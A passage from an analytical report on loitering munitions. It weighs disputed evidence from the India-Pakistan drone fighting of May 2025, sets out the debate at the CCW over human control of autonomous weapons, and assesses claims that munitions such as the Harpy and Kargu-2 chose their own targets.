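| Indian drones shot down or jammed | No number in the official summary | 12, then 25, then 29 on 8 May; 77 by 9 May | Unsettled: Stimson Center and Ladwig report Pakistan's figures only as claims |
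| Pakistani drones launched | 300–400 on the night of 8 May | None until the night of 9 May | Stimson Center thinks the earlier raids happened but cannot settle their size; Ladwig cites over 300, then about 600 |
| Pakistani drones brought down | "A number" on the night of 8 May; a later claim of 413 in Rajasthan | Denied the earlier raids | Stimson Center accepts that most raids failed; total unsettled |
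| Pakistani radars hit | Lahore on 8 May, another the next night, then Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur | Partial damage to equipment near Lahore | Lahore partly accepted; Chunian and Pasrur disputed; no imagery known to Stimson Center for Arifwala |
| Damage in India | Limited, at four bases | "Major damages" at 15 air bases, from all weapons | Stimson Center disputes Pakistan's claim; CISAC calls the final offensive "largely thwarted" |
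| Civilians harmed by drones | Civilian sites "largely unaffected" | One killed on 8 May, later three | Unsettled: Stimson Center reports one death as a Pakistani claim |

India's claim about the radar at Lahore is the best supported, because Pakistan admitted damage at about the same place and time. The claims about Chunian and Pasrur are less certain. In May 2025, the Stimson Center knew of no commercial satellite image that confirmed a hit at either site. Ladwig wrote in February 2026 that open-source images suggested damage to important sensors at both. New images may have appeared by then, but Ladwig does not identify any. A lack of images does not disprove either claim, because a Harop's small warhead can wreck an antenna without leaving damage visible in satellite images. The two studies also date the strikes differently, with Ladwig placing them in the second round of drone attacks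 and the Stimson Center listing them with the air-base strikes of 10 May.

Pakistan's count also has problems. The Express Tribune reported that all 77 drones were Harops. Asif Wazir, a retired Pakistani air force officer, told The New Arab that India had just over 100 Harops in service. If both reports are right, India used about three quarters of them in two days. Other Pakistani accounts contradict the claim that all the drones were Harops. *Drone War* (Ahmad 2026), a paper from a Pakistani think tank, puts the total at 78 but includes Polish Warmates. That number seems to combine the 77 with the single drone that reached its target. If so, Pakistan stopped almost 99 per cent of the drones, compared with roughly 90 per cent for defenders in the Iran war of 2026.

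The highest estimates of Pakistan's raids are just as doubtful. Ladwig takes them from Adrien Fontanellaz, who wrote a study of the air war for CHPM, a Swiss institute of military history. His figure of about 600 for the night of 8 May is at least one and a half times what India claimed. Deccan Herald reported that the institute concedes many of the claims are hard to verify. *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes* (Bilal, 2026), from the same Pakistani think tank as Ahmad's paper, accuses the study of amplifying "the aggressor's narrative". Fontanellaz has since contributed to an anniversary publication with an Indian air-power institute. *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026) celebrates the Indian Air Force's performance. None of this proves him wrong, but it is a reason not to treat his numbers as a neutral check on India's.

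The Diplomat goes further and calls the claim of 413 drones in Rajasthan "unrealistic". It also accepts Pakistan's position that there was only one wave, on 10 May. That is hard to reconcile with the videos and eyewitness accounts of Indian guns and missiles firing on both previous nights. But the Stimson Center found no images of drone wreckage in India from the mornings after, so the gunfire is evidence that raids took place but little evidence of their size.

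Drones probably caused only a small share of the civilian deaths. Dawn's *Indian ‘kamikaze drones’ intercepted* (2025) reported one death each in the districts of Attock, Rawalpindi and Ghotki on 8 May. It is unclear from these figures alone whether a warhead, falling wreckage or anti-aircraft fire killed these people. By comparison, the Stimson Center reported that more than 50 people died in firing near the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

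### Who or what chose the radars

These accounts do not show whether people or software selected the radars that India attacked. The answer depends first on the weapon, since an operator normally picks the target of a Harop but not of a Harpy, which homes in on radar signals. The Stimson Center cites Indian press reports that India used both, and Ladwig writes of "Harop/Harpy-type systems". Neither study establishes which weapon hit the radar at Lahore.

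The Press Information Bureau wrote that loitering munitions destroyed radars and missile systems, "each finding and destroying high-value targets". This could equally describe a Harpy homing on a signal or a Harop whose operator found the target on a screen. Press accounts are no more conclusive, because they describe what the weapons can do rather than what crews did in May. Dawn's *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* (2025) said that Harops "autonomously seek out" radars but can also operate with a human in the loop. The Times of India wrote that the SkyStriker attacks "operator-designated targets".

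The published accounts do not say whether India's Harpys had the later datalink for human targeting, so even proof that India launched them would not show whether people controlled the targeting. The Diplomat reports that Indian drones detected radar signals and passed the radars' positions to command centres. If that is correct, people received information about some of the radars during the flight, but they may have used it to approve a strike, to plan a later one or only to follow events.

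The strikes on the camps raise less doubt about who chose the target, because the camps were at known, fixed locations and Indian planners had selected them before the attack. Pradhan reports that the Nagastra-1 has a range of 15 km under remote control and 30 km in its autonomous mode. "Autonomous" here may mean only that the munition can fly to a given point without a pilot, so a strike at more than 15 km does not show that software chose the target.

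Launch logs and recorded operator video could show who selected each radar, but India has reason to keep both secret. The May 2025 fighting is good evidence that armies will use loitering munitions against radars in a conflict between nuclear powers, but researchers can conclude little from it about autonomous targeting until such records appear.

### Did drones make it easier to attack?

The main worry about escalation, as Pradhan describes it, is that a government may see a loitering munition strike as less provocative because it can hit a valuable target without risking a pilot, and so may order such strikes sooner and more often. Others see these weapons as a safer way to retaliate. The Diplomat argues that drones kill fewer people than missiles, are easier to intercept and tend to cause less escalation. But it also predicts that both countries will use them more often for these reasons,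 even when there is no emergency, which is close to what Pradhan fears.

India would very likely have attacked even without loitering munitions. It had spent two weeks preparing its response to the Pahalgam attack, and on the first night it fired cruise missiles deep into Pakistan's Punjab province, which it had not struck since the 1971 war.

Loitering munitions may have mattered more on the second day. The Stimson Center points out that the fighting could have ended on 7 May, since India had hit its targets and Pakistan had apparently shot down several aircraft. Instead, both sides attacked again, and neither had to risk a pilot over the other's territory. This is a benefit because captured pilots can make a crisis worse. In 2019, India threatened missile strikes to make Pakistan return one (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026, *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*). Losing a Harop leaves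 no prisoner to recover, but that also makes it easier to order the next attack.

India tried to keep its reply limited, describing its attack of 8 May as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's raids. But Pakistan had publicly denied those raids, so many Pakistanis saw India's attack as unprovoked. Even those who believed India's account could object that its drones had flown over Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, while the raids India complained of had mostly targeted smaller places. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told Dawn that sending drones over these cities and against openly military targets was "a significant step up". Ladwig counts such deniable drone raids among the main drivers of escalation in the conflict, because they make it unclear who has attacked and give both sides constant opportunities to respond.

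The drone exchanges also made an attack with heavier weapons less risky for India and gave it a reason to launch one. Every radar that India destroyed left Pakistan a little less able to stop an air attack, and Pakistani crews may have switched others off to protect them. On 10 May, Indian missiles reached most of their targets. The Indian air marshal A.K. Bharti later explained that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, the leadership had decided to strike "where it would hurt".

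Other facts support the case for drones as a limited option. Both governments stopped fighting within hours of the heaviest exchange. The Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises, and concluded that neither side escalated several steps further than it intended. American officials were more worried. CNN reported that Vice President J.D. Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, on 9 May because of "alarming intelligence". The call came before that night's missile strikes, but the intelligence is not public, so it is not clear whether the drone attacks caused the alarm.

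Indian commanders now praise "non-contact warfare", which combines missiles, drones and loitering munitions with cyber operations and avoids sending troops across the border. Lalwani and his co-authors are sceptical for a different reason. They think this approach limits India's losses but hurts the enemy too little to change its behaviour. It could then become routine, like the artillery duels the two armies have fought across the Line of Control for decades.

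On balance, drones seem to have made each step of escalation smaller and further steps easier. This is an inference from a single conflict, and it may be wrong. Even without drones, both sides had artillery and missiles and might have continued with those.

### What has changed since

India soon ordered more loitering munitions. DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a press digest of 24 June, includes a Hindustan Times report on an order of 450 for the army, and another headline in it indicates that the suppliers are private Indian companies. The Press Information Bureau had already written in May that the future lay in "autonomous drones with AI-driven decision-making" and that India was laying the groundwork. The statement does not specify whether those decisions would include choosing targets.

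Much of the other investment is in defence. According to Lalwani and colleagues, Pakistan used so many drones that Indian crews found it hard to assign the right weapon to each one. India has since experimented with small, cheap interceptors, jammers and directed-energy weapons. In August 2025, Modi announced Sudarshan Chakra, a national air-defence system due by 2035. India also accelerated a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military satellites and plans to cut the time it takes to buy weapons to a third of what it was.

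Radio links were another weakness, because many Indian drones used open frequencies that an enemy could easily disrupt. Army leaders now intend to buy more robust datalinks, which would help preserve human control as well as protect the drones. Lalwani and colleagues also list more artificial intelligence and autonomy among the options India may have to consider if it faces China and Pakistan together.

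They write much less about Pakistan. They say it has been improving its tactics and organisation with Chinese help, but do not name any new drones or loitering munitions it has bought.

An article in The Diplomat proposed that India and Pakistan agree to keep drones at least 5 km from the border on both sides, but said the two governments would almost certainly not agree to this.

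## Three views on how much human control is needed

Almost nobody in the debate over autonomous weapons wants armies to use them without any human judgement. People disagree about how much judgement an attack needs, when someone must exercise it, and whether a new treaty should settle the matter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and many governments want a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest. The United States, Russia, Turkey and a few others believe that existing law already sets the necessary limits. Some officers, developers and scholars would let software do more of the work, because they expect this to make attacks more effective and harm fewer civilians. A few governments combine parts of these positions.

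Most of the argument takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a draft set of "elements" for an agreement on 4 September 2026. In November the parties gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that they left open whether it would be legally binding.

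### The case for binding limits

The ICRC, which works to protect people in war and promotes the law of armed conflict, has made some of the most specific proposals. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also wants a treaty, as do Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports the coalition director's estimate of about a dozen opponents. Both figures come from the campaign, but Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that most CCW parties support negotiations.

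Supporters of a treaty argue that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know enough to meet the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. Each duty calls for a judgement about a particular object in particular surroundings. A commander who launches an autonomous munition knows the target profile, the area and the length of the flight, but not which objects will match the profile an hour later or who will be standing next to them. If she can't foresee and limit what the weapon will do, she can't make the required judgements. Existing rules state these duties only in general terms, so supporters conclude that a treaty should say in advance which weapons and uses are too unpredictable.

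Opponents accept most of this reasoning but reject the conclusion. The GGE's draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomes that prohibition and says it reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A critic can fairly ask what a treaty adds if it only repeats that ban. The ICRC answers that the draft is a good enough basis for negotiations but that the final treaty must go further than existing law.

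The moral argument applies even if the weapon never hits the wrong target. Guterres said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line", as IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported. Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit, said in 2018 that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans", because it is humans who apply the law and must obey it. The scholar Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for robot arms control, considers a lethal decision legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate.

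They argue that killing someone deliberately requires a reason that somebody has weighed and can answer for. Software that matches a human shape to a stored profile does not weigh reasons and cannot answer for them. They conclude that if a munition kills a soldier because of such a match, nobody has decided that he should die, and the killing is therefore wrong even if he was a lawful target and the software never makes mistakes.

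One objection is that artillery has always killed people whom no gunner saw. Supporters can answer that the gunner chooses a place and time, while the commander of a munition that searches for people leaves both to a sensor. They can also point to anti-personnel landmines, which explode when someone comes near. Many states banned these mines in 1997, partly because they cannot tell a soldier from a child.

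The ICRC's first proposal, which borrows from the landmine treaty, would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, along with any whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of breaking the law. They would endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom an attacker may not kill. Another reason for the ban is that the weapons might spread to armed groups and criminals. Police forces might also acquire them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

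Its other proposal would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The law also lets armies attack objects that are military only because of their location, present use or intended purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A munition launched while the bus was carrying soldiers might destroy it after civilians had boarded again. A tank's status seldom changes in that way. The proposal reduces this risk but does not remove it, and it doesn't address a lawful target beside an apartment block, where the attacker would still have to judge the expected harm to residents before launch. Earlier versions of the GGE's draft contained the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the final one does not.

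These two proposals fit the legal argument better than the moral one. A tank usually has people inside, and a munition that selects it will kill them without anyone having considered them individually. The ICRC would allow this because the target profile describes a tank. If it is wrong to let a machine choose who dies, it wrongs the tank's crew as much as a soldier on foot. The ICRC's distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds, since software can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a soldier who has given up fighting.

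Campaigners and UN officials differ from the ICRC mainly in emphasis. Edwards reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on weapons that target people "by design or in practice" and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Stop Killer Robots worries that talks about compliance with existing law have sidelined meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warns of biased algorithms and the loss of accountability. All three groups wanted the CCW to negotiate a treaty within a year.

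### The case that existing law suffices

Those who reject a treaty argue that existing law already limits how armies use autonomous weapons, because it governs what attackers do and how much care they take, whatever weapon they use. It has never specified how close to the moment of impact someone must make the decision. In their view, an army already breaks the law if it fires a weapon it cannot direct at a lawful target, so a new "control" standard would either add nothing to that rule or prohibit attacks that are now lawful.

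On one view, the law requires the decisions behind an attack to be careful enough when taken together, and a final approval on a screen is only one way to achieve this. The radar-homing Harpy is an example. Its designers decide which signals the seeker can recognise, and testers find out how often it confuses them. Intelligence officers establish which radars are operating along a stretch of coast. A commander chooses the area and the hours, and a crew launches the munition. Nobody looks at the radar before the Harpy hits it, but these people's decisions have already narrowed down what it can hit.

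*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) develops the point about early decisions. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing weapons as having a human in or on the loop. He argues that these terms draw attention to the last person in the chain and away from the people who designed and tested the system. He gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died. The navy first blamed the crew's mistakes, but civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering had made those mistakes more likely. The ship had plenty of people in the loop, but better design might have improved safety more than adding another person on the bridge.

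The same accident shows a weakness in the argument. The navy charged the ship's captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or introducing the steering system is known to have faced any consequences. If designers and testers exercise part of the judgement behind an attack, someone must be able to hold them responsible for it, and that rarely happens. James Baker, an American judge whom DiNapoli quotes, wrote that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because someone writes the code and chooses to deploy it. Campaigners object that every possible weapon would pass this test, so it cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Article 36 had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 2013.

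American policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The distinction matters because a commander can judge an attack before launch but be unable to control the munition afterwards. "Appropriate" means that the level may vary with the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A Harpy over a sea containing only warships might need no further attention after launch, while a camera-guided munition over a town might need an operator until the last second.

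The United States likes the phrase mainly for this flexibility, which is also why critics object to it. The directive sets no minimum that applies to every weapon, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. DiNapoli similarly criticises the loop terms for setting no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. Unlike his government, he is happy to use the phrase "meaningful human control". He thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard piecemeal and should openly adopt it as policy for choosing and attacking targets. If he is right, American practice is closer to the campaigners' demands than American diplomacy suggests, and the remaining disagreement would be mostly about whether other states can hold Washington to a rule.

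Turkey explained its reasons more fully just before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that the draft allows autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand, and gave navigation and self-protection as examples. The delegate did not mention attacks on targets in that sentence, but if the same reasoning applied to them, launching a Harpy at a chosen area would count as authorising whatever it then did within its instructions.

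Turkey also has legal and industrial reasons for its position. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out detailed rules on targeting, and it does not want the GGE's text to bind it to those rules indirectly. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol either. Governments that call existing law sufficient therefore don't all mean the same law, although the basic rules on distinction and proportionality bind every state. Turkey also builds and exports armed drones, and its delegate insisted that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data. The delegate added that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a treaty. Turkey was still ready to join the consensus on those terms.

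The American position leaves room for some agreement. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to Cyprus Mail. The newspaper lists Russia and Israel among the states that consider existing law sufficient. Russia had not publicly explained its position before the November conference, so its reasons are harder to assess than Turkey's. On the opening day, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over when observers could speak, IBTimes UK reported.

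The ICRC holds that existing law does not deal adequately with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. The bus example is the best evidence for this. The law already forbids attacking the bus once it carries only civilians, but no existing rule specifically forbids a commander from sending an autonomous weapon after it in the first place. Defenders of existing law would reply that a careful commander would decide against sending one anyway. Whether a written rule is necessary depends on how many commanders can be trusted to make that decision under pressure.

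### The case for more autonomy

Some people want software to take over more of the targeting because they think it will do this better than humans. They claim that autonomous weapons have military advantages and that refusing them could lead to the deaths of soldiers and civilians. They usually also agree that existing law is enough, but that is a separate point, since a state could consider autonomous weapons lawful and still see no reason to build them.

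The simplest military argument for letting a munition attack without human approval is that an enemy can jam radio links. A munition that needs a person's approval can't attack if its request doesn't reach that person or the answer doesn't get back. Armies therefore have a motive to let the munition finish the attack alone, and heavier jamming strengthens that motive. Jamming does not by itself justify letting software choose the target, because terminal guidance can steer a munition onto an object that an operator has already marked, even if the link fails during the dive. To justify letting software choose, advocates must make the stronger claim that links will often fail before an operator can find a target.

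Operators are also scarce. Suppose an army wants 200 camera-guided munitions in the air at once. If each one needs its own operator, the army must find 200 trained people and keep 200 video links open. If software does the searching and one person supervises ten munitions, 20 people are enough, but each strike gets less attention. If all ten munitions propose a target within the same minute, their supervisor has an average of six seconds to review each one. An army that wants to fly this many munitions with so few people must then accept very brief supervision or let them strike without human approval.

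Senior American figures have made a related argument about speed. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North America, told the Senate that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. DiNapoli quotes him as saying that this would let them decide "at the speed of relevance", while people would still make the decisions that ethics required of them. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, went further in 2024, saying of always having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

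The need for speed is a stronger reason to reduce human control in air defence than in loitering munitions. DiNapoli describes C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator approves the target, but a former operator said the time available came close to the limits of human reaction. A Harop can circle for hours, so its operator usually has time to check the target again, but may have to decide quickly if a mobile launcher is about to drive away.

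Humanitarian arguments for autonomy begin with human failings. Soldiers under fire are frightened, tired and sometimes bent on revenge, and they shoot too early because waiting may get them killed. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine can hold its fire until it is sure because it has no life to protect. If it also recognised targets more accurately than soldiers do, armies that used it would kill fewer civilians, and a ban would lead to avoidable deaths. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms company Anduril, has made a similar comparison with older weapons, arguing that there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't tell a school bus from an armoured vehicle.

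This argument is serious because it rests on the same concern for civilians that motivates the campaigners. But it depends on machines meeting the necessary standard, and Arkin himself supported a moratorium until they could. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, doubts that they do. She told the American broadcaster NPR, in remarks that IBTimes UK repeated, that current systems don't understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high".

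The comparison with frightened soldiers is also weaker for loitering munitions. A Harop operator sits in a shelter far from the target, and nobody is shooting at her, so she can already wait. She still gets tired and bored, and may still be angry, but she is no longer under pressure to shoot first. For these weapons, the useful comparison is between software and a remote operator who may also have software to help her.

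A separate problem is that the operator's approval may add little. Jeffrey Thurnher, another legal writer whom DiNapoli cites, observed in 2012 that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". If approval adds nothing, an advocate of autonomy may conclude that armies should drop it, while a campaigner would say that they should give the operator more time and better information, or not attack.

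### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, which exchanged drone attacks in May 2025, hold different positions on a treaty, though their votes have moved closer together. In 2023 India, Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia were the only states to oppose the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Pakistan neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. By December 2024 India was no longer among the opponents, which the United Nations listed as Belarus, North Korea and Russia. In November 2025 India voted in favour of a new resolution.

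India's views, which its ambassador set out in August 2024, had changed less than its votes. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said India could support a "politically binding" instrument, meaning a public commitment without the legal force of a treaty. He said that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that states should first agree on a definition. He also asked states not to stigmatise the technology, which India thinks may improve compliance with the law. This combines the American position with part of the humanitarian case for autonomy.

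India (2025) said after its vote that the sponsors had taken account of its concerns, but it still wanted the CCW to handle the matter without deciding in advance what kind of agreement would result. It abstained on one paragraph because it did not think human rights law belonged before that committee. The resolution asked CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and India could vote for those words without supporting a binding treaty. RNA Media reported that in February 2026 India's foreign secretary called human judgement and oversight of military AI "essential", but a state can hold that view whether or not it wants new law.

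Pakistan has long wanted binding rules. Before the CCW's 2016 review conference, it called autonomous weapons illegal, unethical and inhumane, and asked for a preemptive ban and an immediate halt to production. It later took a more moderate position in a UN debate on conventional weapons, where it asked for a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and pointed to its own proposal for one. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper to the CCW on behalf of 44 parties, which included Pakistan but not India. Pakistan is also not listed among the states that opposed or abstained in the General Assembly's vote of December 2025.

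Military interests may explain part of the difference. India has bought the Harpy and the Harop and ordered hundreds more loitering munitions after the fighting, so it has more to lose from a strict treaty. But the ICRC's two proposals would not have ruled out India's attacks on Pakistani air-defence radars, which are military by nature. The proposals would affect India more if its future drones used software to pick out people, or vehicles that soldiers happened to be using. Pakistan used armed drones despite supporting a treaty, and the ICRC's proposals would still allow it to fly them with an operator in charge.

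### What each position would allow

Governments and campaigners rarely say whether particular models are acceptable. The table below applies their published arguments to three kinds of loitering munition, and some entries are inferences.

| Munition | Binding limits | Existing law suffices | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes in on radar signals without an operator, like the Harpy | The ICRC would allow it against military radars if users can foresee and limit the effects. Article 36 would also require meaningful control over each attack. | Lawful if planners know enough about the area and its radars before launch | Allowed, and preferred where the enemy jams radio links |
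| Strikes a target that an operator picks from video, like the Harop | Allowed. Campaigners would add that the operator needs enough time and information. | Lawful if the operator and planners meet the usual duties | Allowed, but jamming and a shortage of operators limit its use |
| Searches for a class of object and attacks by itself | Banned if the class is people. Allowed against tanks and other objects that are military by nature, if the effects are predictable. Not allowed against civilian vehicles that soldiers are using. | No class excluded in advance. Depends on testing, the place and the expected civilian harm. | Allowed once the software makes no more mistakes than people do |

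All three positions allow the operator-guided munition, and none would ban every use of the Harpy. They differ most over munitions that search for a class of object, especially when that class is people.

Several of the disagreements are about facts. One is how often jamming stops an operator from choosing a target, and how often it only interrupts a dive she has already ordered. Another is whether onboard software can tell a tank from a tractor in smoke, or a fighter from someone who is surrendering. A third is whether an operator with a few seconds and a small image prevents mistakes or approves nearly everything. Good answers would help to decide whether autonomy saves civilian lives and whether an operator's approval is worth the military disadvantages of requiring it.

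States also disagree over whether a commander can meet her legal duties entirely before launch, or whether someone must assess each target when the munition finds it. They have not settled whether munitions released together count as one attack, for which a single judgement at the start may be enough. They must also decide whether "control" should become a separate legal duty, which an army could breach even when it hit only lawful targets.

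Better evidence cannot settle the moral disagreement. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths would accept the machine as soon as it was shown to cause fewer of them, but someone who believes that a machine must never select a human being for death would still object, however accurate it proved to be.

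## Have loitering munitions chosen their own targets?

Some loitering munitions can select a target without an operator, and the Harpy could already do this when IAI first tested it in 1989. It is much harder to establish that one has killed a person this way. Reports have claimed or implied that this happened in Libya in 2020, in eastern Ukraine in 2024 and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is the best of the three, but most of it comes from Ukrainian officials, and the drone hit a wall before it reached its presumed target.

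### Capability, use and death

Press reports often conflate three claims about a weapon: that its sensors and software can pick out a target and start an attack, that someone launched it in that mode on a particular occasion, and that it killed somebody when launched that way.

It takes different evidence to show that a loitering munition can choose its own targets, that it has done so, and that it killed someone as a result. A brochure or a recovered computer can show the capability, but many munitions have several modes, so neither shows which mode a crew chose. To prove use, an investigator needs the settings for that flight or a credible account from the people who launched the weapon. To prove a death, the investigator must also link the victim to that munition rather than to a shell or piloted drone that landed nearby. Terminal guidance does not prove any of the three claims, because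 someone has already chosen the target.

The table applies this test to six cases. "Claimed" means the answer depends on the word of someone with an interest in the matter.

| Case | Capability | Use | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy and similar radar-homing munitions, since 1989 | Well established | Likely, but no public record ties it to a particular strike | Not shown |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | UN experts alleged it without publishing proof | Not alleged |
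| Ukrainian quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | Claimed by a developer | Claimed by the same developer | Claimed: about two soldiers |
| Russian V2U, since February 2025 | Likely | Claimed by Ukrainian specialists | None reported |
| Ukrainian drones in Crimea, 2026 | Claimed by a former minister | Claimed by the same former minister | None reported |
| Russian Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Likely | Likely, on Ukrainian evidence | Three civilians, though the software was apparently not aiming at them |

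### What the catalogue of 24 munitions can show

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) collects what was publicly known about 24 models at the beginning of 2023. Three mainly attack radars, eight armoured vehicles and thirteen people. Campaigners worry most about the last group, although a munition built to attack people may still need an operator to choose its targets.

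The two researchers worked from makers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, older catalogues and open-source intelligence on social media. They did not use the weapons or see them tested. They describe their entries as indicative, and they recorded that no data were available when they found nothing about a feature.

Watts and Bode's entries separate automated flight from automated attack, because a munition that flies itself to an area may still wait there for an operator's decision. Even basic facts about a munition can be uncertain. Analysts call the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese munition that hunts radars, an autonomous weapon, but Watts and Bode say only that it can "possibly" detect and attack radar signals without direct human supervision. Taiwan planned to build 104 of them.

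The question is hard to answer partly because makers, armies and analysts use the word "autonomy" in different senses. Public descriptions of the same weapon can also be vague or contradict each other. More seriously, a munition may have automated features that its owners never switch on. Watts and Bode's catalogue is therefore evidence only about capability, and they write that "we cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded".

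Most makers of newer munitions say that a person must authorise each strike. The weapon may be physically unable to strike without authorisation, or the requirement may be only a setting or a rule that its users could change. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a software update or a new sensor can, within a week, greatly expand what a weapon does. So a catalogue entry from January 2023 may no longer describe the weapon an army flies today.

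Makers' more recent advertising leaves this unclear. In 2025 IAI still advertised autonomous attack for the Harpy and as one of the Mini Harpy's two modes. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu, lists an "autonomous and precise hit" and target identification among the drone's features. Both phrases could describe a drone that selects its own target or one that helps an operator recognise a target and then dives on it.

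### Radar-homing munitions

The claim that loitering munitions can choose their own targets is easiest to accept for those that home in on radars, since a Harpy attacks any matching signal by itself. Watts and Bode describe a later version, the Harpy NG, that can detect a wider range of frequencies. If it cannot find the target its operator designated, it can attack a secondary target or crash in an area set aside for that purpose, depending on how the crew programmed it.

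According to a description that Watts and Bode quote, the Mini Harpy can select a target fully autonomously when it uses its radar seeker, but it needs a human in the loop when it uses its camera against something that gives off no signal. Calling it "autonomous" without this distinction might wrongly suggest that it picks out vehicles or people by sight.

The Harpy has probably been used in combat. Several states have bought it, and the original model had no datalink, so any crew that fired one at an enemy would have left target selection to the seeker. But public records do not link a Harpy to a particular strike, either in Nagorno-Karabakh or in Pakistan, where an operator-guided Harop may have hit the radar at Lahore instead.

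Weapons had already selected targets before the claims about Ukraine and Libya, so it would be wrong to describe every new claim as the first case. A weapon that selects people, or the objects around them, from a camera image would be new.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported claim of this kind came from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The claim concerned fighting in 2020 between the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft, or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data connection between operator and munition.

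The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that one soldier can carry, with a range of about 10 km and a flight time of half an hour. Newspapers reported in May 2021 that one had hunted down a person without anyone telling it to, but the Panel claimed less than that. It attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so remotely piloted aircraft might have carried them out. In that passage, the Panel did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or cite a flight record, recovered software or a particular strike that would show how the drone was operating.

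The statement about the data connection alone also does not establish that a munition selects its own targets. Such a munition needs no connection, but neither does one that dives on a target its operator marked before the link broke. The Panel's description of a capability to "find" targets does suggest that it had self-selection in mind.

There are also doubts about whether the drone can choose its own targets. STM's promotional films show an operator choosing the target and starting the attack, after which the drone performs only the dive. The company has released film of several Kargus flying in formation, but has never publicly demonstrated them finding and selecting targets by themselves. Its chief executive at the time, Murat Ikinci, did say that the Kargu had facial recognition, which would imply that it could search for particular people. However, a claim made to attract buyers is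 not evidence of what happened in Libya.

The Libyan case therefore remains an allegation. A body with investigative authority said the weapon was used, but there is no published proof that readers can check and no documented killing.

### The "Terminator mode" test near Chasiv Yar

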